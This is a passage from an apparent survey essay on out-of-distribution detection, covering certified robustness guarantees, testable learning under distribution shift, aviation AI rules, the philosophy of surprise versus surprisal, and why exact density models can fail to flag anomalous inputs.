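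The guaranteed AUROC compares the actual confidence on each reference image with the bound $B(x)$ for each OOD image, so no attack within the radius can push the actual AUROC below it. A classifier of house numbers kept 96.3% accuracy and had guaranteed AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.989 on three collections of other photographs, at a radius of 0.03. A classifier of handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.990 on unaltered handwritten letters, but its guaranteed AUROC at a radius of 0.3 was only 0.033. The strongest attack the researchers tried lowered the actual AUROC to 0.538, so the true worst case lies between 0.033 and 0.538.

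Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided the need for a shallow classifier. Their system, ProoD, adds a small network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is in-distribution, and only this network needs certified limits. The system mixes the main classifier's prediction with an even split over the $K$ labels:

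$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{classifier}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

However confident the classifier is, the system's confidence cannot exceed $\frac{K-1}{K}q(x)+\frac1K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. With ten labels and a proof that $q$ stays below 0.2 near some image, the system's confidence near that image stays below 28%.

On photographs of nine kinds of animal, ProoD had 97.3% accuracy and detected aircraft with an AUROC of 0.998. Its guaranteed AUROC at a radius of 0.01 was 0.674. An attack lowered the AUROC of ordinary outlier exposure from 0.997 to 0.004, so even a modest guarantee is a large improvement against an attacker. The guarantee was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where the guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was 0.197.

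Meinke and colleagues also proved that, under a condition that held in every case they checked, the system's confidence falls towards $1/K$ as an image is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Ordinary networks of this type usually become more confident instead. But engineers normally scale images to a fixed range, so a deployed network rarely receives such inputs.

An operator has to choose a threshold, and the guarantees nearly disappear once it is set. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method of the time, including theirs, could give a useful limit on the miss rate under attack. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report figures for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a threshold that passes 95% of reference images. Averaged over several OOD sources, the proved limit on the miss rate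 was 72.5% for Bitterwolf and colleagues' method and 100% for ProoD, which does not rule out an attacker getting every OOD image through.

### Certificates by adding noise

Franco and colleagues, based mainly at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, wanted a certificate for any classifier, without special training. They used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions. Let $p$ be the highest averaged probability for any label. If $p$ exceeds 1/2, they prove that the smoothed classifier's confidence stays below

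$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for every change whose Euclidean length is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.12$ and $p=0.6$, the limit is 0.80 for changes up to a length of about 0.03. For comparison, altering all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 is a change of length 0.55. The researchers estimated $p$ from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier and not to the original one.

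The full system, DISTRO, adds a denoising model to ProoD. On CIFAR-10, the reported guaranteed AUROC is 0.890 for Euclidean changes and 0.595 for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. The reported guaranteed miss rate is 67.9%.

The 0.890 is weaker evidence than it looks because, unlike the 0.595, it is not a lower limit on the AUROC under attack. The theorem does not apply when $p$ is 1/2 or less, which is what a good detector should produce on OOD images, and Franco and colleagues gave every image in that range a score of 0. For the rest, they compared upper limits for reference images with upper limits for OOD images. When $p$ is above about 0.66, the upper limit is greater than 1 and excludes nothing.

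Their proof could support a more useful certificate. It bounds the change in smoothed confidence by $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance, even when $p$ is 1/2 or less. With $\sigma=0.12$, a change of length 0.03 can raise any image's smoothed confidence by at most about 0.2, so an OOD image that starts at 0.2 would provably stay at or below about 0.4.

All these certificates start from an image already known to be OOD. If Bitterwolf and colleagues' classifier gives a new image a confidence above 22.7%, that image cannot be within 0.01 of the chimpanzee photograph, but it could still be a different photograph of a chimpanzee. The researchers found low limits on confidence around images from collections they had not used in training, but that is an experimental result about those collections, and the proof does not extend it to new ones.

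### A limit on average error in a batch

Neither kind of guarantee concerns whether the model's outputs are correct. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, addressed this directly. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from a training distribution $D$ and a batch of unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution $D'$. It either rejects the batch or returns a classifier $\hat f$. In the simplest version, some function $f$ from a known class gives the correct label for every input, in training and in deployment. The algorithm must satisfy two conditions:

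- **Soundness.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, if the algorithm accepts, then $P_{x\sim D'}[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]\le\epsilon$.
- **Completeness.** If $D'=D$, the algorithm accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The definition assumes nothing about which inputs $D'$ produces. Soundness limits how often the algorithm accepts a batch and returns a bad classifier for it. With $\delta=0.01$, the algorithm might make this error on 10 of 1,000 difficult batches. Completeness applies only when nothing has changed, so an algorithm may reject a harmless shift.

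The number of samples needed to check whether two distributions are close overall can grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$. Klivans and colleagues avoid this by checking only the properties that matter to the chosen class of classifiers. One of their algorithms compares the moments (averages of products of a few coordinates) of the batch with those of the training distribution. If the moments match, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier.

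This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on a limited set of moments. If two polynomials nearly agree in training and the relevant moments match, they also nearly agree in deployment. To connect this to the true labels, the proof uses two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution, one below $f$ and one above it on every input, including inputs that never occurred in training.

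A simpler algorithm works for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The training data restrict the boundary to a small range of angles, and the remaining candidates disagree only on inputs in a thin wedge. The algorithm rejects the batch if too many of its inputs fall in the wedge.

### The assumption about labels

No test on unlabelled data can check whether the correct labels have changed. Suppose two hospitals produce indistinguishable scans, but the second counts smaller shadows as disease, so 10% of scans have a different correct label there. Because the scans have the same distribution, completeness requires the algorithm to accept the second hospital's batch. A classifier that matches the first hospital's labels perfectly will be wrong on 10% of that batch.

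Klivans and colleagues account for such conflicts with the quantity

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in C}\big[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\text{err}_{\text{deploy}}(f)\big],$$

the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class $C$ can achieve on both sources. In the hospital example, every classifier gets each disputed scan wrong at one hospital or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. The general guarantee allows an error of $\epsilon$ plus a constant multiple of $\lambda$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a term proportional to $\lambda$. An operator without labels from deployment cannot calculate $\lambda$, and so cannot turn the guarantee into an actual error rate without assuming a value for it.

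### The extension to neural networks, and its cost

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the method to networks that predict a number. They measure error as the square root of the average squared difference from the correct value. If their algorithm accepts, then with high probability its predictor $h$ satisfies

$$\text{err}_{\text{deploy}}(h)\le \min_{f}\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\min_{f'}\big[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f')+\text{err}_{\text{deploy}}(f')\big]+\epsilon,$$

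where $f$ and $f'$ range over a class of networks. If the best network for the training data has an error of 0.1, and the best compromise has errors of 0.1 in training and 0.15 in deployment, the limit is $0.35+\epsilon$.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues require that extreme inputs be rare in the training distribution. They also need some limit on how large the correct values can be in deployment, and they prove that such an assumption is necessary.

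The algorithm fits its own predictor $h$ by a form of polynomial regression, and the guarantee compares $h$ with the best network in the class. An operator therefore cannot use the algorithm to certify an image classifier or language model that has already been trained.

The running time depends heavily on the type of network. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) units and bounded training inputs, it is polynomial in the number of dimensions, the size of the labels and $1/\epsilon$. For a broader class of networks, it grows as 2 to the power of roughly $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon$, where $k$ is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the number of layers. With 100 first-layer neurons, three layers and $\epsilon=0.1$, that exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

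Some simpler problems are also intractable. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning convex sets in $d$ dimensions with this guarantee takes time exponential in $d$, whereas ordinary learning to a fixed accuracy takes time roughly exponential in $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, for $d=100$ that is $2^{100}$ steps rather than $2^{10}$.

Even where the computation is feasible, the guarantee covers only average error, so any single prediction may still be wrong. With $\epsilon=5\%$, a classifier may get 500 of 10,000 inputs wrong, and these could include every image taken in fog. The operator also has to collect a batch before the algorithm can accept or reject it, and the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change afterwards.

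A related framework, PQ learning, is closer to what an OOD detector does because it lets the algorithm abstain on part of the input space instead of rejecting the whole batch. But its guarantee still bounds only an average error, and Klivans and colleagues note that PQ learning is at least as hard as their own problem. The known algorithms rely on a kind of learner that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time even for very simple rules.

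### Aviation's unfinished rules

In aviation, a developer may have to defend a monitor to a regulator. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is still writing its rules for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

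The agency's concept papers give more detailed guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation. It adds "advanced automation", which EASA defines as systems that may operate with limited or no real-time human intervention. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aviation, includes OOD inputs in its safety assessment and covers runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other air traffic.

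EASA's approach requires developers to define an operational design domain, the operating conditions for which they design the machine-learning component. An engineer then knows which conditions the calibration data for a conformal test should come from. A monitor can also check inputs directly against the domain, as the operating-conditions monitor does in Dario and colleagues' runway system. But the aircraft's position and angle can be within their limits while a truck is on the runway, so this check can miss the truck. With advanced automation, there may also be no pilot to respond to an alarm, and the aircraft then needs an automatic fallback that can cope with the unfamiliar input.

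## What surprise, and its absence, show about expectation

None of those guarantees covers the claim that the deployed model expected its input. People can easily make that claim by mistake, because "low surprisal" sounds like "not surprised", which sounds like "expected". Philosophers have debated whether a person's lack of surprise shows that they expected something, since reactions are easy to see but expectations are not. The debate began with a question about eyesight, but the arguments apply to any attempt to infer a prior state from a missing reaction.

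### Surprise as a sign of belief

Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), gives the example of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the person has to notice a contrast between what they believed before and what they believe now, so they must have had a belief to begin with. A loud bang, by contrast, can startle a creature that had no view about what would happen next. Davidson went on to argue that only creatures with the concept of belief can have beliefs at all, but the dispute about eyesight depends only on the claim that surprise requires a prior belief.

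*Is Seeing All It Seems?* (Clark, 2002) describes how Daniel Dennett turned the idea into a demonstration. A volunteer stares at Dennett's nose while Dennett holds a playing card in each outstretched hand and slowly brings both arms in. People can see colour only in a fairly small central part of the visual field, so the volunteer cannot name a card's colour until it is much closer to the centre than most people would guess. *Surprise, surprise* (Dennett, 2001) reports that people often laugh and shriek at such demonstrations. Dennett concludes that they had expected to see colour and detail out to the edge of their vision, since "surprise is only possible when it upsets belief".

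This argument targeted *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001), which holds that seeing is a way of exploring the world and does not require a detailed picture of it in the head. Clark explains the idea with the example of a person holding a bottle. Their fingers touch it at only a few points, but they feel a whole bottle because they know what their fingers would meet if they moved. Likewise, people take the world to be full of detail that they can reach by moving their eyes. On this view, they have no "ideological commitments" about how sharp their visual field is, so they are not mistaken about it.

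### Which belief does the surprise upset?

Dennett's demonstration is one of many. In an experiment that Clark describes, people read from a screen that showed real text only in a window of about 18 characters around the point of gaze. The rest was junk, but the window moved with their eyes, so they noticed nothing odd. In another, a stranger asked passers-by for directions, and two people carrying a door walked between them while a different person took the stranger's place. Half of the passers-by didn't notice the change. When viewers counted passes in a film of people playing with basketballs, 35% missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the group.

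People are often astonished by these results, but their astonishment does not show that they believed their eyes worked like a camera. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) argues that the findings count against the scientific theory that the brain builds a detailed internal model of the scene, but do not show that the visual world is an illusion. Cohen, in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, accepts that people are surprised and asks which false belief could explain it. The belief that the world is rich in detail cannot, because it is true. Nor can a belief that their mental representations are rich in detail, since most people have no beliefs about mental representations unless they study vision. Cohen thinks the experiments overturn a banal belief, of a kind that thousands of other results also overturn.

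The psychologist Daniel Simons, whom Clark quotes, gives a plausible explanation for the surprise: people wrongly assume that important events will grab their attention. That belief is about their own ability to notice things and involves no theory of vision. Times Higher Education's *Seeing can be misbelieving*, a book review, points out that tests of how well people judge their own memory or reasoning often give surprising results too. The astonishment is good evidence that the experiment contradicted something people expected, but several expectations could explain it, and Dennett's argument needs a particular one.

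Surprise may not even require a belief that the event won't happen. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman imagine someone who buys half the tickets in a lottery with a large prize and wins. The buyer had no more reason to expect a loss than a win, but Baras and Na'aman think some surprise would still be fitting. If so, surprise requires only that the person did not expect the event.

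### Two inferences from a lack of surprise

In later work, Noë argued from the absence of surprise. People constantly turn their heads, squint and step closer to see something properly, and they are not surprised that they have to. On what Noë calls the snapshot view of experience, anyone who opens their eyes has the whole scene in mind at once, in sharp detail. Someone committed to that view should find it strange to have to look around, so Noë concludes that ordinary people are not committed to it.

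Roberto Casati and Elena Pasquinelli (2007), in *How Can You Be Surprised?*, reply that lack of surprise is too common to show what a person expected. Someone who walks down a busy street passes dozens of strangers without surprise, although they expected none of them.

The example of the strangers shows that we can't infer "she expected $q$" from "she was not surprised by $q$". But Noë infers something different from her lack of surprise, namely that she was not committed to a proposition $p$ that conflicts with $q$. The busy street is not a counterexample to this inference. A pedestrian who was sure that the police had cleared the street would be surprised to meet a stranger there, so an unsurprised pedestrian probably had no such conviction.

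Noë's inference is valid if anyone committed to $p$ would be surprised by $q$. That is often false, for instance when the person does not notice $q$. Clark describes a card trick in which a computer shows six cards, asks the viewer to pick one silently, and then shows five cards. Viewers are amazed that their card has gone, but all six have been replaced by new cards of the same general type, such as kings, queens and jacks. Viewers believe that the other five original cards are still on the screen, and the new cards contradict that belief without surprising them. Clark suggests that they had stored only something like "lots of royal cards", which the new set matches.

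Noticing is also a matter of degree. Cohen cites experiments in which people could not say which part of a picture was changing, even though they looked at that part longer than at others. A person may therefore report no surprise even though their visual system has registered a difference.

The inference can also fail because the person is used to $q$. O'Regan and Noë retell a case from Hermann von Helmholtz of a patient born blind with cataracts who, after gaining sight, was surprised that a round coin changes shape so drastically when turned. Sighted people learned this long ago, and their lack of surprise is reasonable evidence that they have a practical expectation about how things look from different angles. In the same way, people who aren't surprised at having to look around have probably learned that they must. But they could still agree, if asked, that they see everything in sharp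 detail at once, because an ordinary glance never tests that opinion.

### What an expectation is

Casati and Pasquinelli use the example of a soda in the fridge to discuss weak and strong views of how much must be in a person's mind for them to count as expecting something. On a weak view, someone who believes there is a soda in the fridge already expects to find it, even while thinking about something else, and the expectation is little more than a readiness to be surprised if the soda is missing. On a strong view, the person must also form a separate mental state about what they are about to find as they open the door.

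Casati and Pasquinelli favour short-lived expectations of the second kind. Beliefs can last for years, whereas an expectation arises when someone acts, concerns what the action will reveal, and disappears once the action is over. This would explain how people can be surprised by something they already knew. Someone who drank the last soda yesterday may still reach for one today and be surprised by the empty shelf. They believed the soda was gone, but habit produced an expectation that it would be there.

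Such an expectation is also narrow in content. Casati and Pasquinelli contrast "ideological" content, such as a general view about how vision works, with "anecdotal" content, such as an expectation of seeing the colour of this card now. So Dennett and Noë can both be partly right. A volunteer who shrieks at the playing card had an expectation about that card, as Dennett says. O'Regan and Noë deny that the volunteer had a general view about the visual field, and the shriek does not show otherwise.

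Baras and Na'aman count more things as expectations. They pass a particular tree on the way to their office every day, and say they expect it to be there even when they are absorbed in a philosophical problem, because they would say so if asked. They also hold that they implicitly expect not to meet a pink elephant on the path, although the idea had never occurred to them.

Both uses are acceptable, provided that a conclusion about one is not taken as a conclusion about the other. In the generous sense, the pedestrian expected strangers, since busy streets are full of them. This resembles a generic prior, which would fit almost any busy street. The pedestrian had no situational expectation of the man with the red umbrella who came round the corner at noon. A lack of surprise at the man is compatible with either kind of expectation, and with never having thought about him.

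### Improbable facts that surprise nobody

Surprise also differs from surprisal, the logarithmic measure of improbability that language models supply. Baras and Na'aman discuss John and Lisa Robinson, a couple from Tennessee who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. For someone who knew the odds, the news of their win had a surprisal of about 19.5. Baras and Na'aman argue that the news should not surprise a stranger, because someone was likely to win and it makes no difference to the stranger who did. They compare it to learning that a tree has exactly 10,581 leaves. But the same news, with the same surprisal, is astonishing to the Robinsons' friends.

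Something with a probability of 1 can also surprise people. Standard probability theory gives mathematical truths this probability, and so a surprisal of zero, but most people are surprised to learn that 1/89 equals 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 and so on. Each term is the next Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two), shifted one place further to the right.

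Baras and Na'aman propose that surprise is fitting to the extent that a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person. A fact can be significant because it affects something the person cares about, matters morally, gives a reason to revise important beliefs, or forms a striking pattern. If the Robinsons had won their $533 million on their 53rd anniversary, with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 pm, the pattern alone would merit surprise.

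The theory is about which facts merit surprise, and people do not always react as they should. But there is some evidence that significance also affects people's actual judgements about surprise. In a study that Baras and Na'aman cite, participants who heard about a student failing an exam expected the student to be more surprised if the exam was important.

Philosophers disagree about how closely surprise corresponds to improbability. If a fair coin lands heads 92 times in a row, the sequence has a surprisal of about 64, the same as any other sequence of 92 tosses. The philosopher Martin Smith argues that it would be irrational to be surprised, since no single toss was surprising and the tosses were independent. Baras and Na'aman reply that unsurprising events can add up to a surprising one, because the combination may be much less expected than its parts and also more significant. A referee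 of their paper suggested that significance affects only how excited people are, not how surprised. Even if the referee is right, improbability alone doesn't make something surprising, since hardly anyone is surprised by the exact number of leaves on a tree, however improbable that number is.

People usually have expectations about broad kinds of outcome, whereas surprisal depends on how specifically someone describes what happened. "Somebody won" and "the Robinsons won" describe the same event, but the first has a surprisal near zero and the second a surprisal of 19.5. So a person's calm reaction does not show that they gave the specific outcome a high probability.

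### How much a lack of surprise is worth

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say when Casati and Pasquinelli's objection succeeds. Let $E$ mean that a person expected an event, and $N$ that the person showed no surprise at it. Then

$$\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(\text{not }E\mid N)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\cdot\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(N\mid\text{not }E)}.$$

The lack of surprise supports expectation only as far as it is likelier with the expectation than without it. Suppose that a share $s$ of people who did not expect such an event would be surprised by it. The denominator of the last fraction is then $1-s$. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a lack of surprise multiplies the odds of expectation by at most

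$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Where surprise is rare, its presence can reveal a lot about what someone expected, but its absence reveals almost nothing. Suppose one unexpected passer-by in 100 surprises a pedestrian. The pedestrian is then at most about 1.01 times as likely to stay calm when the passer-by was expected as when they weren't. If an expected passer-by causes surprise only once in 1,000 cases, surprise is ten times as likely when the passer-by was unexpected.

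The result is different for events that would surprise nearly everyone who did not expect them. In one of Baras and Na'aman's examples, someone walking home on their birthday could notice their friends' bicycles parked outside the building. Suppose that 95% of people who did not expect a party would be visibly surprised when they opened the door, and that 90% of people who did expect one would show no surprise. If the guest of honour shows no surprise, the odds that they expected the party rise by a factor of 18, for example from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1. Casati and Pasquinelli are therefore right about passers-by but wrong if they mean that a lack of surprise can never be evidence of what someone expected.

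A person's calm is evidence this strong only if they noticed the event, are not used to it, and care enough about it that they would otherwise react. The comparison must also include every other explanation of the calm. If the same friends visit every Friday, a guest of honour who finds them there on a Friday may be unsurprised without having guessed that there was a party. Her calm then supports "she expected company" much more than "she had worked out their plan".

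The same calculation applies to Noë's argument, with $s$ as the chance that someone committed to the snapshot view would be surprised at having to look around. If that chance were 90%, a lack of surprise would multiply the odds against the commitment by up to 10. For an adult who has been turning their head since infancy, the chance is probably much lower. Thousands of unsurprised glances are not much stronger evidence than one, because whatever stopped the person from being surprised yesterday will probably stop them today.

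### From people to networks

Low surprisal on a token means, by definition, that a language model assigned the token a high probability given the preceding text. An engineer therefore doesn't have to infer the probability from a reaction, and in this respect knows more about the model than Dennett could know about a volunteer. If "the model expected this token" means only that the model gave it a high probability, the claim is true of any low-surprisal token.

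The claim is less certain for a whole message, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose a message has ten tokens, the first with a surprisal of 7 and the others with 0.1 each. The average is 0.79 and the perplexity only about 2.2, which looks unremarkable. But the model gave the first token a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, and the other nine were easy to predict only because the first had revealed what kind of message this was. The surprisal of the opening tokens, or the total for the whole message, is therefore a better guide than the average to what the model expected before the message arrived.

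High surprisal is an equally poor guide to what the model did not expect. If a model puts all its probability on a command succeeding, but spreads it evenly over 50 ways of saying so, each has a surprisal of about 3.9. As with the Robinsons' win, only the exact outcome was improbable, not the kind of outcome. A typicality test would not flag it, because 3.9 is also the average surprisal under the model's own probabilities.

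Low surprisal also leaves open why the model gave a high probability. In the to-do list example, a situational expectation and a generic prior both favour the success message, so its low surprisal barely changes the odds between them. But if the model gave a high probability to an error message after the request for 31 February, it had very likely used the date. (Researchers can look for this difference by changing the context while keeping the message the same.)

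All this assumes that the surprisal comes from the deployed model. Feng and colleagues' perplexity score does not, and neither does the density of a separate model fitted to reference data. Such scores may still indicate the deployed model's surprisal if the two models usually agree. Language models with similar training often will, at least on common text. But an engineer has to check this by comparing both models' probabilities, and agreement is most doubtful for unusual inputs, where a detector matters most.

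An ordinary classifier has no expectations about its inputs, because it assigns probabilities only to labels. When it gives "cat" 99%, it is predicting the label of a photograph it has already received. A Mahalanobis score on its activations measures how unusual the photograph is, but engineers fitted the means and covariance matrix after training, and the classifier does not use them.

If expectation is defined weakly, so that a system expects whatever would not set off its alarm, then a classifier with a detector attached expects every image that passes. In this sense, "the system expected this image" means only that the image passed, so it gives an operator no further reason to trust the output. Viewers of Clark's trick also "expected" the five new cards in this sense, since the cards matched the little that viewers had stored about the old ones.

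## Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

A separate density model reveals little about which inputs are unusual for the deployed model, but it might still show whether an input resembles the reference data. The 2018 experiments cast doubt on even that, because models trained on photographs assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs. Better models should fix this if the cause is poor estimation, but even an exact model of the reference distribution could fail if density is the wrong measure.

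Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still describes the problem as common in normalising flows. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports it in recordings of brain activity, where smoothing a recording raised its density and heavier smoothing raised it further.

### How a small error could cause the failure

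In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these models' detection failures to estimation error. They argue that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, so the true density of such an image would be zero and a perfect model would detect every one.

A model can be very wrong about house numbers even if it generates plausible photographs and never seems to generate a house number. Zhang and colleagues show that this takes very little error. Suppose the reference distribution consists of a million equally probable images, and the OOD source produces 10,000 others. If a model takes 1% of the probability away from the reference images and spreads it evenly over the OOD ones, each reference image has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each OOD image has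 a probability of 1 in a million.

Every OOD image therefore ranks above every reference image, and the AUROC is 0. Yet 99% of the model's samples are correct, and the average surprisal of reference images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With 100 OOD images instead of 10,000, an error of 0.01% would also give an AUROC of 0.

The same arithmetic applies to the real failure. Glow typically gave a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a photograph. If each kind of image were spread evenly over its own region, the region of house numbers would have to be more than $2^{3300}$ times smaller. An image has 3,072 values, so this amounts to about one bit less freedom per value. Zhang and colleagues consider such differences plausible, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one.

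*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuous version, in which a model has two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. One holds 99.9% of the probability and forms a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The other holds 0.1% and forms a thin thread, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The centre of the thread has ten times the density of the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from the thread.

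Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a detector that estimates the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an input. An input passes only if both its density and this number are high. The detector matched or beat the best earlier results from the same kinds of model. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found a similar pattern when they searched for images to which diffusion models give unusually high density. Many were cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, which ordinary sampling does not produce and the training data did not contain.

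### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

These examples explain how a good model can be wrong about OOD images, but not why the error favours house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the networks. They studied flows built from coupling layers, each of which leaves one part of the image, $x_a$, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, $x_b$:

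$$x_b \;\mapsto\; \big(x_b+t(x_a)\big)\,e^{s(x_a)}.$$

Training favours large values of $s$ because they increase the volume term in the density. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x_b+t(x_a)$, which moves the output away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the density there. A large $s$ therefore raises the overall density only where $-t(x_a)$ closely predicts $x_b$. As a result, an image gets a high density if the network can predict some of its pixels from the others.

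Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a network that learned this from clothing can also predict the pixels of handwritten digits, most easily in large patches of one colour. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the layers predict one half of an image from the other, an early layer instead encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. This also worked on digits, although the flow had trained only on clothing.

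Narrowing the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ made such copying harder, and the flow then gave clothing a higher density than digits. The same change helped less with a flow trained on celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

Changing the data helped more, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they trained flows on an image classifier's activations instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the reference data, the AUROC for detecting house numbers by density was 0.73. With faces or house numbers as the reference data, AUROCs were close to 1. The activations had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. Flows also ranked tables of measurements correctly, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why.

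The usual training objective cannot rule out these errors. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with the same values on the training examples and arbitrarily high values on a chosen set of OOD points. The network's design and training procedure determine which of these densities it learns.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a better solution exists by training a PixelCNN++ to assign higher density to images of clothing and lower density to images of digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell by less than 1%, from −1,550 to −1,562. This supports the estimation-error explanation, but the researchers had to train the model on the digits it was meant to detect.

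### The case against the typical set

The rival explanation is that house numbers really have a high density under the reference distribution, but occupy so little volume that they practically never occur. A detector should then check whether an input belongs to the typical set. Zhang and colleagues object that this explanation requires the reference distribution to produce house numbers at least occasionally, in which case no detector can separate the two sources perfectly. That is true, but the unavoidable error could be far too small to matter.

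They also point out that when the two sources overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitted a smaller Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. This result counts against using density as a score, but it does not show that real sources never overlap. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is a ratio of two densities, and a wrong model may happen to rank inputs more like that ratio does.

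Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the typical set excludes the most probable sequence, which is all heads. Replacing one of its sequences that has 600 heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. An engineer who worries about a stuck sensor has good reason to exclude a constant sequence, but that reason comes from knowing how sensors fail, not from the reference distribution.

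Typicality tests would work under either explanation, so their success does not show which one is correct. Even if a model wrongly gives house numbers too high a density, the test would still flag them because that density is far from the average.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) offer evidence that a perfect density model might not solve the problem. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 images, and low density under it detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.02, so the failure is not peculiar to deep networks. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so this result could also come from a bad estimate.

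### Density depends on how the data are written down

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would survive a perfect model. An image file is only one way to record a scene, and someone could rewrite it in another format without losing any information. They propose that, given unlimited data, a detector's verdict should not depend on the format. Density fails this requirement. If an invertible function $f$ rewrites $x$ as $f(x)$, the new density is

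$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=p(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose the reference data have density $2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The point 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and the point 0.3 a density of 0.6, so 0.3 looks more abnormal. Now record $x^2$ instead of $x$. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so the new density is $2x/2x=1$ everywhere and all points look equally normal. If the data are recorded as $x^4$, the new density is

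$$\frac{2x}{4x^3}=\frac{1}{2x^2},$$

which is about 0.62 for the original point 0.9 and 5.6 for the original point 0.3. The order has reversed, although each number describes the same object as before and the density is exact in all three cases.

Typicality tests have the same weakness. When the data are recorded as $x^2$, every point has exactly the average log-density, so a typicality test passes all of them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any density above zero everywhere on a convex space, some change of coordinates gives the points almost any densities one chooses. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow maps the reference data exactly onto a standard Gaussian, an image's distance from the centre may be a poor measure of how abnormal it is.

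Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with ordinary pixel values, which may seem less contrived than such rewritings. They generated 15,625 pixels, of which about one in 1,000 was white and nearly all the others were close to black. The near-black shades occupied 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both had the same density. Most people would pick out the white specks as the anomalies, but an exact density model would instead flag a dark grey that is almost invisible among the black pixels.

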